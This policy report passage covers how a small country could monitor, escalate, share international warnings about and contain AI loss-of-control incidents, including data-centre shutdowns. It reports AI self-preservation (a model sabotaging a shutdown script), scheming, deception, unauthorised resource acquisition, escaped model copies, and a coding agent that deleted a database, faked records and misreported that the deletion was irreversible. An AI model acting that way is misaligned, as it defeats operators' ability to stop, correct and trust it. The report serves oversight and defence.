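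Cloud companies and data centres can see when a customer rents far more chips than usual, or when a closed account's work reappears under another name. A jump in rentals is weak evidence by itself, since a successful start-up also rents more chips, but it is much stronger when combined with a false identity or reports that the same machines have been used in attacks.

These sources may not show whether an AI system is responsible, let alone whose it is, but they can reveal things that developers miss. Gomez and colleagues, for example, studied a group of influence campaigns linked to Russian military intelligence. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors had uncovered the campaigns without any data from AI companies.

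### Seven indicators and how much outsiders can see

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the American Institute for Security and Technology, proposes seven indicators of loss of control. It applies a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to watch for missile launches and troop movements. In this method, an indicator is something to look for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. The paper mentions traces that some of the indicators leave, but doesn't sort them by who could see them. The last column is this report's judgement of what would be visible outside the developer.

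| Indicator | Meaning | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to comply | Very little; most of the evidence is in the model's reasoning records |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or the system's own operators | Scattered complaints |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | Answers that contradict independent records |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | An agent that keeps running after an order to stop |
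| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or help beyond what is permitted | Odd connections, requests for permissions and data transfers |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation | Unexpected failures after good test results |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour | Changing answers to a fixed set of test questions |

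Unauthorised resource acquisition is the easiest to see from outside, because an agent has to get more access from somebody else's system. An operator can see self-preservation when trying to stop the agent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which one OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made such sabotage less common, so the figure is poor evidence of how often it would happen in a hospital.

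A careful customer could notice deception, goal misgeneralisation or drift, but each can look like an ordinary software fault. The coding system that wiped a company's database in 2025 also created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly reported that the deletion could not be undone. Anyone who relied on the system's account would have been misled, so hospitals need records that their AI agents cannot edit.

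Scheming is almost invisible from outside, and manipulation is hard to recognise from a few complaints. All seven behaviours would probably be hidden if the model were still inside its developer's lab. So a lack of reports from domestic monitors is only weak evidence that a foreign model is under control.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the indicators appear only in research. Level 3 requires consistent patterns across several real deployments, and at level 5 control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work. The levels describe the general state of AI risk, much like a terrorism threat level, but the researchers don't say which level applied when their paper came out. A government could use the levels to decide how many specialists to keep on call. They are less useful for deciding during an incident whether to shut down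 an account. The researchers also warn that by level 4 the systems concerned may already be in use at scale.

### Criteria for escalating an incident

Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Officials work through them in order:

1. Was AI a cause, and how confident are the assessors?
2. Is the incident outside the scheme's scope, for example because it is military?
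3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leave the developer, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that officials should assess them together?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
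8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

If the answer to the third question is yes, officials escalate immediately, even if no harm has occurred. This is modelled on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Officials also escalate severe harm that crosses borders. For near misses and some smaller cross-border incidents, they issue an alert, which means sharing information or offering help, and they discard the rest.

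Gomez and colleagues tried the scheme on ten incidents. It escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. It worked best on sudden, severe events in which the role of AI was clear, and less well on harms that build up from many small cases. Ten incidents are too few to establish how reliable the criteria are. All ten were also already notable, so the test provides little evidence of how often the scheme would escalate something harmless.

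For a country without a frontier lab, the first and third questions are the hardest. Hugging Face could not have answered the third in July, and a hospital might not know that AI was involved. The invented country therefore treats an answer of "unknown" as a reason to keep investigating. Like Gomez and colleagues, it leaves out intent, which officials can rarely determine in the first hours.

### A ladder of three thresholds

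An escalation threshold is a condition, agreed in advance, that when met gives named people the power to act. The invented country has three, and an incident becomes a declared crisis when it reaches the highest.

| Threshold | Evidence required | Who decides | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | One credible warning from abroad, or one unexplained sign at home, such as an agent using a password nobody gave it | Duty officer at the cyber agency | Call an AI specialist and civil protection; order the organisation to preserve its records; ask other operators whether they see the same thing |
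| Alert | Matching signs from two independent sources, or one confirmed case of an agent copying itself or returning after removal | Head of civil protection, advised by the cyber agency | Call in staff for manual work; have the cyber agency isolate affected systems and prepare to suspend accounts |
| Crisis | An essential service is about to exceed its tolerance and its fallback isn't working, or serious harm continues after isolation | Head of civil protection, with a minister's agreement | Declare a crisis; direct infrastructure operators; ask other governments for help |

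In the domestic copies scenario, a hospital might call at 02:00 to report an agent using a technician's password. The duty officer declares a watch and asks other organisations whether they have seen similar activity. At 03:10 a bank reports connections from the same rented chips. This is enough for an alert, and the head of the cyber agency suspends the account. At 05:00 the attacks resume from a new account and reach the records of intensive-care patients. Isolation has failed, so the head of civil protection calls the minister.

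The ladder doesn't delay urgent local action. A hospital can switch to paper whenever it needs to, and the duty officer can isolate an agent that is already doing harm. A watch ends after 24 hours unless the officer renews it, because otherwise it could become permanent and nobody would take it seriously.

### False alarms and delay

Lower thresholds detect a crisis sooner but also cause more false alarms. Suppose a country has two monitors, one based on cyber reports and the other on bank data. Each gives a false alarm on 5% of days and has an 80% chance of detecting a real crisis on its first day. Their errors are independent.

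| Rule for calling in staff | False alarms a year | Chance of detection on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Either monitor is enough | About 36 (365 × (1 − 0.95²)) | 96% (1 − 0.2²) |
| Both monitors must agree | About 1 (365 × 0.05²) | 64% (0.8²) |

If calling in staff costs $50,000 each time, requiring both monitors saves about $1.7 million a year but makes the country 32 percentage points less likely to respond on the first day of a real crisis. If such a crisis happens once in ten years, the expected annual cost of that extra risk is 0.1 × 0.32, or 3.2%, of the damage a late response would cause. Requiring both monitors is therefore cheaper unless a late response would cost more than about $54 million. An outage in one clinic would cost much less than that, but several days without electricity could cost far more.

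The ladder avoids some of this trade-off. An alert from one monitor is enough to start a watch, and if each watch costs $2,000 in staff time, 36 watches a year cost about $72,000. A watch gives the specialist a chance to find a second sign within hours. For threats to the power supply, the country might reasonably call in staff on a single sign. Disconnecting the payment network should require much stronger evidence because it has serious side effects.

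Real monitors are unlikely to be fully independent. A faulty software update could set off both at once, which would make false alerts more common than the table shows. The calculation also leaves out the effect of false alarms on staff, who may stop responding if they are called in for nothing 36 times a year. The country can replace the assumed 5% with a measured figure by running both monitors for several months before anyone acts on them. The 80% is harder to check because the country has never had this kind of crisis.

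## Writing an agreement to share warnings between countries

In the invented country, one credible warning from abroad is enough to start a watch, but no foreign government has to send one. Governments have already agreed to warn each other about dangerous diseases and nuclear accidents. These agreements are useful models for AI, partly because states have sometimes failed to follow them.

### Disease outbreaks

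The International Health Regulations bind 197 parties and give the World Health Organization (WHO) the job of receiving and checking warnings. An annex contains a flowchart, called the decision instrument, that tells officials which events to report. Even one case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza counts. For most other events, officials answer four questions, as listed by PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas:

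- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO through its national focal point, an office that must be reachable at all times. The government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to send the notification, so it can take three days to warn the WHO and still meet the deadline.

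The WHO can act on reports from sources other than the affected government. It can then ask that government to verify them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. Countries should also report risks they detect outside their own territory, for example when an infected traveller arrives. An AI agreement needs a similar rule, because the first country to notice a runaway model may be one it attacks.

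The WHO usually can't share a government's notification with other countries until it has declared an international emergency, confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries, or established that control measures are likely to fail. This makes reporting less risky for the government but delays the warning to its neighbours.

Amendments to the regulations took effect for most parties on 19 September 2025. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows the changes line by line. The WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", its highest level of alert. If a government refuses the WHO's help and the risk is large enough, the WHO now "should", rather than "may", tell other countries what it knows. A new committee of member states will promote compliance, but it can only advise. Governments rejected a proposed early alert for events that fall short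 of an international emergency. Eleven countries, including the United States, have rejected the amendments, seven of them because they first need approval from their parliaments.

*Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes the bargain behind the regulations, in which countries report outbreaks early and others limit the disruption to travel and trade in return. Both sides of the bargain failed during Covid-19, the hardest test of the regulations. China was slow to report the first cases in Wuhan, and by 3 April 2020, 96 countries had imposed border measures.

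### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention on early notification. The duty to notify, set out in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could affect safety in another country.

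The government with jurisdiction over the facility sends the warning, even if a private company runs the facility. It must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which passes the warning on, but the convention sets no deadline in hours. The government first reports what happened, when and where, then promptly sends fuller information, including the known or assumed cause, the weather, the protective measures taken and the likely course of the release. It has to share only what it knows at the time, but it must keep sending updates.

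Under Article 8, a country that has no nuclear industry but borders a nuclear state outside the convention can ask the IAEA to help it study and set up radiation monitoring. A similar clause for AI could help countries without frontier labs watch for incidents when a developer's home government refuses to join the agreement.

A weakness of the convention is that the government that controls a facility can dispute both whether the facility caused a release and whether the release was serious enough to require notification. In late 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the release to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible. It could also have argued that it had no duty to notify, because the amounts that reached other countries were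 too small to endanger health.

### Cyber incidents

National cyber response teams mostly warn each other voluntarily. A team or company that discovers an attack decides whether to share it, and labels the message to show how far it may travel. Many teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by an international association of response teams called FIRST:

- Red information is only for the individuals who receive it.
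- Amber information can go to people in the recipient's organisation and to its clients, if they need it to protect themselves. A stricter version excludes clients.
- Green information can circulate within the security community but not publicly.
- Clear information can go to anyone.

The labels have no legal force, but a team that ignores them may stop receiving warnings. A sender can also give parts of the same message different labels, for example by marking a victim's name red and the address of an attacking computer green.

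During the WannaCry attack of 2017, experts shared information with each other, but the warning was slow to reach the people who needed to act on it. The attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the exchange of information between companies and Britain's cyber agency as informal but fast and effective. By that evening a researcher had stopped the spread by buying a web address. Even so, some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough.

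### Why countries withhold warnings

South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of Covid-19 on 22 November 2021, and the country notified the WHO on 24 November, according to The Conversation's *Travel bans aren't the answer to stopping new COVID variant Omicron*. Within days, dozens of countries banned travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa" for its skill at detecting variants (Rediff, 2021). The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made the same complaint on behalf of Botswana and South Africa, according to UN News' *COVID-19*.

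The bans did little to contain the variant. By early December, 37 countries had reported cases, and the African Union (2021) concluded from patients with no travel history that Omicron was circulating globally before South Africa detected it. Britain had been the first to ban flights. *Omicron*, a paper on lessons from the discovery, reports that the variant was the dominant strain there by 15 December, when Britain lifted its ban. The bans may have given some countries a little extra time, which even a critical comment published by SAMRC, South Africa's medical research council, accepts as possible.

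Critics plausibly feared that other governments would hide future variants, but their fear isn't evidence that any government has done so. The financial reason to stay silent is better documented. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* cites estimates that SARS cost the world economy $40 billion and that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests. Some of those losses would have happened without any official report, because people also avoid a disease they hear about from the press.

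The health regulations were supposed to protect South Africa from unnecessary travel restrictions. They require countries to choose the least restrictive measure that would work and to explain major restrictions to the WHO within 48 hours. But the WHO can only ask a government to reconsider. *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* calls the Omicron response an unprecedented breakdown of norms on travel restrictions.

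An AI warning could provoke a similar reaction. If the invented country reported that escaped copies were running in its data centre, other governments might block all traffic from the country, cutting off its banks and exporters as well as the copies. A country that hosts a frontier developer would have different worries, such as lawsuits, a fall in the company's share price and rivals learning about its weaknesses.

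A reporting country therefore needs other members to promise that they will limit their response to the accounts or services involved, explain it and end it promptly. It also needs help with the incident, so that it gains something by warning others. Zhang and colleagues say the EU encourages companies to share information quickly by assuring them that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A similar promise between governments would be easy to make, but it wouldn't have prevented the travel bans.

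### Existing channels for AI warnings

The closest thing to an international AI warning system is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of ten public bodies that test AI. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement (2024) covers research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. Members intend to share results "as appropriate", but the statement doesn't mention incidents or require anyone to issue warnings.

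In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK government said Britain would coordinate it. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a July meeting in Seoul and the network's first joint guidance, which, in keeping with the new name, explains how to choose tests, compare results and keep records. The American institute's priorities could also limit what it shares. In February 2026 its parent agency, NIST (2026), said the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

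Some institutes also have bilateral agreements. In April 2024, for example, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on joint testing and research. Such memorandums are normally not legally binding, and no published one is known to require a government to warn another about an AI incident. Officials who test models together may well call each other in an emergency, but Chile and Nigeria can't count on getting a call.

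The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is a forum for discussion, so neither handles emergency warnings. Chatham House suggests that the UN's digital technology office could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders.

None of these channels carries a duty to warn. EU law comes closest, since it requires the AI Office to pass some incident reports to a member state, but that doesn't help a country outside the EU.

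### Draft clauses

The invented country proposes the following agreement to its neighbours. It borrows from the three older systems where it can.

| Clause | Draft wording | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A party must warn the others if an AI system keeps acting after its operator has tried to stop it, or if copies of a model escape their operator's control. It must also warn them of any AI incident that meets two of four tests: it is serious for a country; it is unusual; the system has reached or tried to reach computers abroad; other countries are likely to cut off a service because of it. Parties must not wait for proof of the cause or the developer's name. | Health |
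| Deadline | A party telephones within one hour of learning of the incident, writes within six hours, and sends an update every 12 hours until the incident ends. | Nuclear, with hours added |
| Minimum content | The warning states what happened, when and where, how to recognise it, what has worked against it, and what the sender doesn't know. | Nuclear |
| Contact points | Each party keeps two duty officers reachable at all times on telephones that do not depend on a cloud service. | Health and nuclear |
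| Confidentiality | The sender labels each part of the message red, amber, green or clear. Unlabelled information counts as amber. | Cyber |
| Onward sharing | Recipients may always tell operators how to recognise and block the threat. They need the sender's consent to name a developer or victim, unless lives are in danger. | New |
| Help | Parties answer a request for specialists within two hours. They help members with little AI expertise to set up monitoring. | Nuclear, extended |
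| Protection | A warning is not an admission of fault. Restrictions on the sender's networks must be as narrow as possible. The party imposing them must give reasons within 24 hours, and they lapse after 72 hours unless it gives new ones. | Health, tightened |
| Testing | The parties make one unannounced call to each contact point every three months and hold a joint exercise every year. They share the response times with each other. | New |

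Several events in 2026 would have met the trigger. The break-in at Hugging Face was unusual and came from outside the company's systems, probably through computers in more than one country. A government that learned of it could have sent a warning without knowing whose agents were responsible. The British institute's agents took unusual actions on the live internet, so Britain would have had to call the other parties on 28 July, a week before it disclosed the incident publicly. The sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June would also have counted if hospitals in several countries had depended on them.

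The third test requires an actual attempt to reach computers abroad. Almost any system on the internet could reach them, so if that ability were enough, any unusual AI failure would trigger a warning. The first test refers to harm to a country because losing a database can be a disaster for one company without concerning anyone else.

The rule on onward sharing is likely to cause the most argument. Intelligence services often give information on condition that the recipient doesn't share it, and a developer may ask for the same promise. But a warning that the duty officer can't pass to hospitals is of little use. The draft separates the signs of an attack, which operators need immediately, from details about who was responsible, which can usually wait. A sender could still leave out a sign that would reveal how it was watching the attackers, and the other parties couldn't tell.

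### A warning clock

Most warnings about a frontier model would reach a country without frontier labs through several organisations. Suppose a developer confirms at midnight that its model has copied itself to outside computers. The developer takes six hours to prepare a warning, its home regulator takes five hours to check it, and a partner country takes four more to get permission to share it. The receiving country's duty officer then needs an hour to reach hospitals and banks.

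| Step | Passed along the chain | Sent to all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Developer confirms the escape | 00:00 | 00:00 |
| Developer sends its warning | 06:00, to its regulator | 06:00, to every contact point |
| Home regulator passes it on | 11:00 | – |
| Partner country passes it on | 15:00 | – |
| Operators in the invented country receive it | 16:00 | 07:00 |

If copies reach the country's data centre at 10:00, a warning sent to everyone gives operators three hours to prepare. The same warning passed along the chain arrives six hours after the copies do. The difference would be much larger if offices were closed. If the regulator received the message at 18:00 on a Friday and didn't open it until 09:00 on Monday, this step alone would take 63 hours.

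Sending a warning to everyone at once also spreads mistakes. If each of 30 members sent two false warnings a year, every member would receive 58. At $2,000 for each watch, a member would spend $116,000 a year on false alarms, and its duty officers might start to ignore the calls. A warning sent to 30 governments might also leak to attackers or the runaway system itself. The parties could reduce both problems by immediately sending everyone a short message on how to recognise the threat, then sending a longer one after specialists have checked the details.

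The clock starts when the developer confirms an escape, which may be long after it happened. If confirmation takes eight days, as it did at OpenAI in July, passing the warning between governments nine hours sooner would make little difference, but an early report from the victim could help a lot. The agreement therefore also lets any member start the clock, including one that is under attack and doesn't know why.

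### Drafting agreements before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on strong international rules for AI until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They want officials to draft agreements now so that leaders can adopt them quickly when such a crisis comes. They draw on three past crises to make their argument.

Wilkinson and colleagues' best example of a fast response is the one to the 2008 financial crisis. Major economies were suffering at the same time, officials understood how the failures spread, and central banks already had the power to act. The G20 group of large economies took on a bigger role, and governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for new risks. But developing countries had little influence over the rules that followed, though the crisis had hurt them too. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that countries that don't prepare for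 an AI crisis could be shut out of rule-making in the same way.

WannaCry led Britain to centralise its response to cyber crises, but it changed little internationally because, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, no international institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready to use. During Covid-19, an institution and a binding agreement did exist. The WHO declared an emergency in January 2020 and tried to coordinate the response, but governments still adopted policies as different as Sweden's voluntary measures and China's strict lockdowns.

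Covid-19 is therefore evidence against relying too heavily on written agreements. The health regulations already had deadlines, contact points and rules on border restrictions, and governments broke them when frightened or embarrassed. The regulations may still have improved the response, but the comparison can't show by how much.

Chatham House cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration, as an example of successful advance drafting. American-led negotiators had a full text ready years before governments could agree on it. The paper advises fixing the main duties early, dividing the rest into parts that suit different crises, and using existing institutions for enforcement.

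This example is a better model for rules that governments adopt after a crisis than for warnings. Phasing down a gas can wait a few months, but a warning agreement that isn't in force when a model escapes can't help anyone until the next escape. Five months was quick for a treaty, but the nuclear convention still came far too late for Chernobyl's neighbours. A small country should therefore try to bring the warning clauses into force now, and keep advance drafts for subjects that are harder to agree on, such as compulsory shutdowns.

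### Whether the host countries would sign

One objection is that the United States and China would refuse to join, or would join and withhold warnings when it mattered. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that the United States resists binding rules because it sees no reason to limit its AI industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home, and that China resists them because it can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights and training.

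A duty to warn requires less than that, because it would neither restrict what developers build nor let inspectors see a model. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted the nuclear convention during the Cold War, when they trusted each other very little. A new agreement could make joining easier in the same way the convention does, by letting members opt out of compulsory arbitration and including no penalties.

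Compliance is the harder problem. A government has little reason to hide a large nuclear accident when its neighbours' instruments will soon detect it. But an AI system that escapes control inside a developer's network may leave no trace abroad for days, and the developer's government may not know about it. A host country could sign the agreement in good faith and still have nothing to warn other countries about, because its law gives the company 15 days to report an incident.

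If the host countries did not join the agreement, its members would miss warnings of this kind. They would still share reports from victims, data centres and cyber teams, which are often the first evidence outsiders get. Members with enough market power could also require developers to notify them directly, and the agreement would oblige them to pass those warnings on to smaller members.

### Bilateral, regional and global versions

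| Version | Advantages | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral, with a better-informed country | Quick to negotiate; the partner may share sensitive details | Depends on one government, which may have promised a developer secrecy |
| Regional | Neighbours often share cables, banks and suppliers, so they can compare signs of the same incident | Members may have no contacts at a frontier developer |
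| Global | Could include the host countries and warn everyone at once | Slow to negotiate; the need for consensus weakens the duties |

Chatham House thinks it is most feasible to start emergency cooperation among allies that already exchange intelligence. It suggests building on groups such as the EU, the G7 or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and on the network of AI institutes. That may well be the fastest route for countries inside those groups, but it gives countries outside them another reason to worry about being left out, as developing countries were after 2008.

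The invented country first signs the draft with three neighbours. The nuclear convention needed only three countries to enter into force, and governments could apply it provisionally while they completed their legal procedures. The four cyber agencies can also apply their agreement provisionally and start test calls within weeks. The country then seeks a bilateral agreement with a member of the AI institutes' network, because a member is more likely to hear from a developer.

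The two agreements must be compatible. If the bilateral partner forbids the country to pass warnings on, the duty officer could learn of an escaped model and be unable to tell either neighbouring countries or the hospitals. The country therefore asks the partner to approve in advance a short message that the duty officer can send to both.

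## Using the data centres on national territory

A neighbouring government may warn the invented country that its data centre is running copies of an escaped model. Mengesha and colleagues say that a country can more easily cut off compute on its own territory. In their pilot, containing compute was one of four capabilities needed only in scenarios that threatened humanity's existence, so a country might never need it. But they also judged that a government would have to prepare all but one of the 13 rated capabilities in advance.

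### Where AI compute is, who owns it and who uses it

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates each country's share of compute from customs records and domestic chip production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% is in China, and the remaining 18% or so is in all other countries combined. Official figures provide little independent confirmation. The US Federal Reserve (2026) has published charts of large AI clusters, but it drew them from Epoch's data and treats the Chinese totals as lower bounds.

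Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These totals include chips the companies keep abroad. According to Gupta, 90% of India's AI compute runs on American servers.

The company that owns a data centre is often not the one using it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, which rents most of its chips, used 10% to 15% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the total between them. A data centre's users can also change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee that its rival xAI had built for itself.

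Malaysia shows how hard it can be for a host country to know how many AI chips it has. American and Chinese companies are spending billions of dollars on huge data centres there (Satariano and Wu, *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*, 2026). China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, but a government that relied on its own trade records to count its chips could be badly wrong. The United States is now tightening chip restrictions on Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to stop Chinese companies from using a loophole, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026).

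The United Arab Emirates has a more mixed position. It hosts an Amazon cloud region, which managers in the United States ultimately control, but it also has Core42, a domestic cloud company that its regulators can reach directly. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates what a country's companies do from what happens on its soil. Swiss companies carry out nine activities in the AI supply chain, only one of them in Switzerland. Vietnam is the reverse, with four activities on its territory and one linked to a Vietnamese company. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of connection establishes government control by itself.

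### Knowing the sites and their customers

A government that wants to use its power over data centres needs a register of the large ones. For each site, the register should list:

- the owner of the building, the company that runs the machines and any resellers
- the number and type of chips, and the site's maximum power
- the network cables, backup generators and batteries
- the essential services that run there
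- two people who can carry out an order at any hour.

Much of this information is available without the companies' help. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to catalogue 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. A government can also consult its electricity company, which knows every large connection. Smaller clusters inside ordinary data centres are harder to spot, so operators should have to register them. Operators should also report changes within days, because sites grow quickly. xAI, for example, brought a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026).

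*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that American policymakers are increasingly interested in methods of verifying where a chip is. They want to catch smugglers, but the same methods could help a host country check its register. A chip's location would not show what it was computing.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the country's cyber rules to large data centres above certain thresholds. Ministers proposed making Ofcom, the communications regulator, solely responsible for them. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), a member of parliament asked whether Ofcom could find enough skilled staff. A small country would have the same difficulty, and might do better to start with a register of ten sites than with a new inspectorate.

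Operators also need to know who their customers are. A cloud company should check a customer's legal identity, who ultimately controls the account and the source of payment, and resellers should have to do the same. An escaped copy needs only a few servers, so the invented country requires a basic check on everyone who rents AI chips. It requires a fuller check on large customers, because those who rent thousands of chips could train a dangerous model. The models that Bengio and colleagues reviewed couldn't reliably pass such checks, but a human accomplice could, and a later model might.

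The contacts are the cheapest part of the register. The cyber agency calls each site once a month at an unannounced hour. Whoever answers has to confirm the call through a second channel and name the colleague who could suspend an account that night. If nobody at the site can do this, the agency learns of the problem before a crisis.

### Finding the suspect work

Suppose a hospital reports that an agent is connecting from a particular internet address. The data centre has to match the address and time of the connection to a machine, then match the machine to an account. This could take minutes if one company owns the building and runs the cloud. It could take much longer if the building's owner rents a hall to a cloud company, which rents servers to a reseller, which rents them to the customer. The building's owner may see only electricity use and network traffic. The reseller knows the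 customer's name but may be in another country.

These companies may not know what their customers are running. Cloud companies often promise not to look, and encryption may prevent them from doing so. Officials therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as the traffic, the payment history, the date the account opened and other accounts that share its passwords or cards. A large, steady load on thousands of chips looks like training. A few busy servers sending requests to hundreds of outside systems look more like an agent at work, but they could equally belong to a legitimate security company scanning its clients.

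### Four ways to stop the computing

Once officials have identified a suspect, or run out of time to find one, they can choose among four measures. The times below are planning assumptions, which a government should replace with results from its own drills.

| Measure | Time after the order | Evidence needed | What keeps going | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one customer | 15 to 60 minutes | Records linking an account or set of chips to the harmful activity | Copies on other accounts and at other sites | A mistaken order stops an innocent customer's work |
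| Cut network links | 15 minutes to 2 hours | Harmful traffic from the site, even if the customer is unknown | The model itself, inside the building | Every customer on those links goes offline, and the operator's remote staff lose access |
| Stop the site | 1 to 6 hours | Activity on many accounts, or activity that returns after a suspension | Copies at other sites | All services in the building stop, and some take days to restart |
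| Cut power | Minutes for the grid supply; hours or days if generators start | An operator that refuses an order or has lost control of its machines | Copies at other sites | Lost data and evidence, possible damage, and a shock to the electricity grid |

Officials needn't take these measures in order. If a model is sending its weights abroad and nobody knows which account it is using, cutting the links first makes sense, because suspending the account an hour later would be useless. The cut should be as narrow as the equipment allows, and many operators can isolate one hall or one group of servers.

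Cutting power is the least reliable of the four options, because data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through an outage. Some also make their own electricity, usually with gas turbines, because they couldn't get a grid connection soon enough. The order would then have to cover the fuel supply and the generators as well as the substation. The grid operator also needs a warning, since the sudden loss of several hundred megawatts of demand can disturb the supply to everyone else in a small country.

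### Keeping the evidence

A fast shutdown can destroy the only evidence of what happened. A server's working memory, which may hold the model's instructions, recent messages and passwords, is lost when the power goes off. Cloud companies also routinely wipe machines and rent them to other customers, so an order to suspend an account has to require the operator to keep that account's servers out of service.

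If there is time, the operator should isolate the machines from the network, then copy their memory and disks before turning them off. If an agent is already tampering with intensive-care records, officials should stop it even if that means losing the evidence.

The logs may help other countries more than the country that holds them. They can show where the model came from, which systems it contacted and whether it sent a copy of itself elsewhere. A file of weights could reveal who developed the model, if the developer agreed to compare the file with its own models.

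Operators should keep account and traffic records for at least several months. OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face, so a company that kept records for only a week would already have deleted the first day's. Keeping records for longer reduces privacy, but the law can limit this by covering only connection records, not the contents of messages. The seized weights are dangerous in themselves, so the invented country stores them offline in a sealed room, under the control of two agencies.

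### A country that hosts 600 megawatts

The invented country has one data centre with 10,000 AI chips. A larger neighbour hosts 600 megawatts of AI computing at three sites. Chips differ in speed, so researchers often count them in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips, if the sites resemble Colossus in early 2025? | 600 MW × (200,000 chips ÷ 300 MW) | 400,000 |
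| How many H100 equivalents, if they resemble OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025? | 600 MW × (1.7 million ÷ 1,900 MW) | About 540,000 |
| What share of the compute running worldwide at that time? | 540,000 ÷ 16 million | About 3.4% |
| What share a year later, if the country adds nothing? | 540,000 ÷ (16 million × 2.6) | About 1.3% |

The figures for Colossus come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and those for OpenAI and the world total come from Epoch AI. The second row is higher than the first because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. The 16 million figure is based on the assumption that companies take three months to install new chips. If they take six, only about 12 million were running, and the country's share was 4.5%. The last row uses the 2.6-fold annual growth given in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Electricity gives a rough check. Ostrovsky estimates that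 AI used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026. If the total was 30 gigawatts, 600 megawatts was 2% of it.

These sites could train a frontier model. If each H100 equivalent sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, all of them together would reach 10²⁶ operations in a little over five days. Schwab and colleagues use that amount of training compute to identify a frontier developer. A real run would probably use only some of the chips and take longer. It might also span all three sites, since companies can link data centres with fibre-optic cable.

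A halt would stop such a run. The chips constantly exchange results, so losing even one of the three sites could stall the others. Developers save their progress at intervals and could restart elsewhere from the last saved version, but they would first have to find hundreds of thousands of free chips. In a tight market this could take weeks or months, which would give the host time to investigate.

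Copies of a finished model are much harder to stop this way. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights fill 25 chips, and four ordinary servers with eight chips each can run one copy. The four servers need about 36 kilowatts, less than one ten-thousandth of the country's 600 megawatts, so nobody could find them by reading the site's electricity meter.

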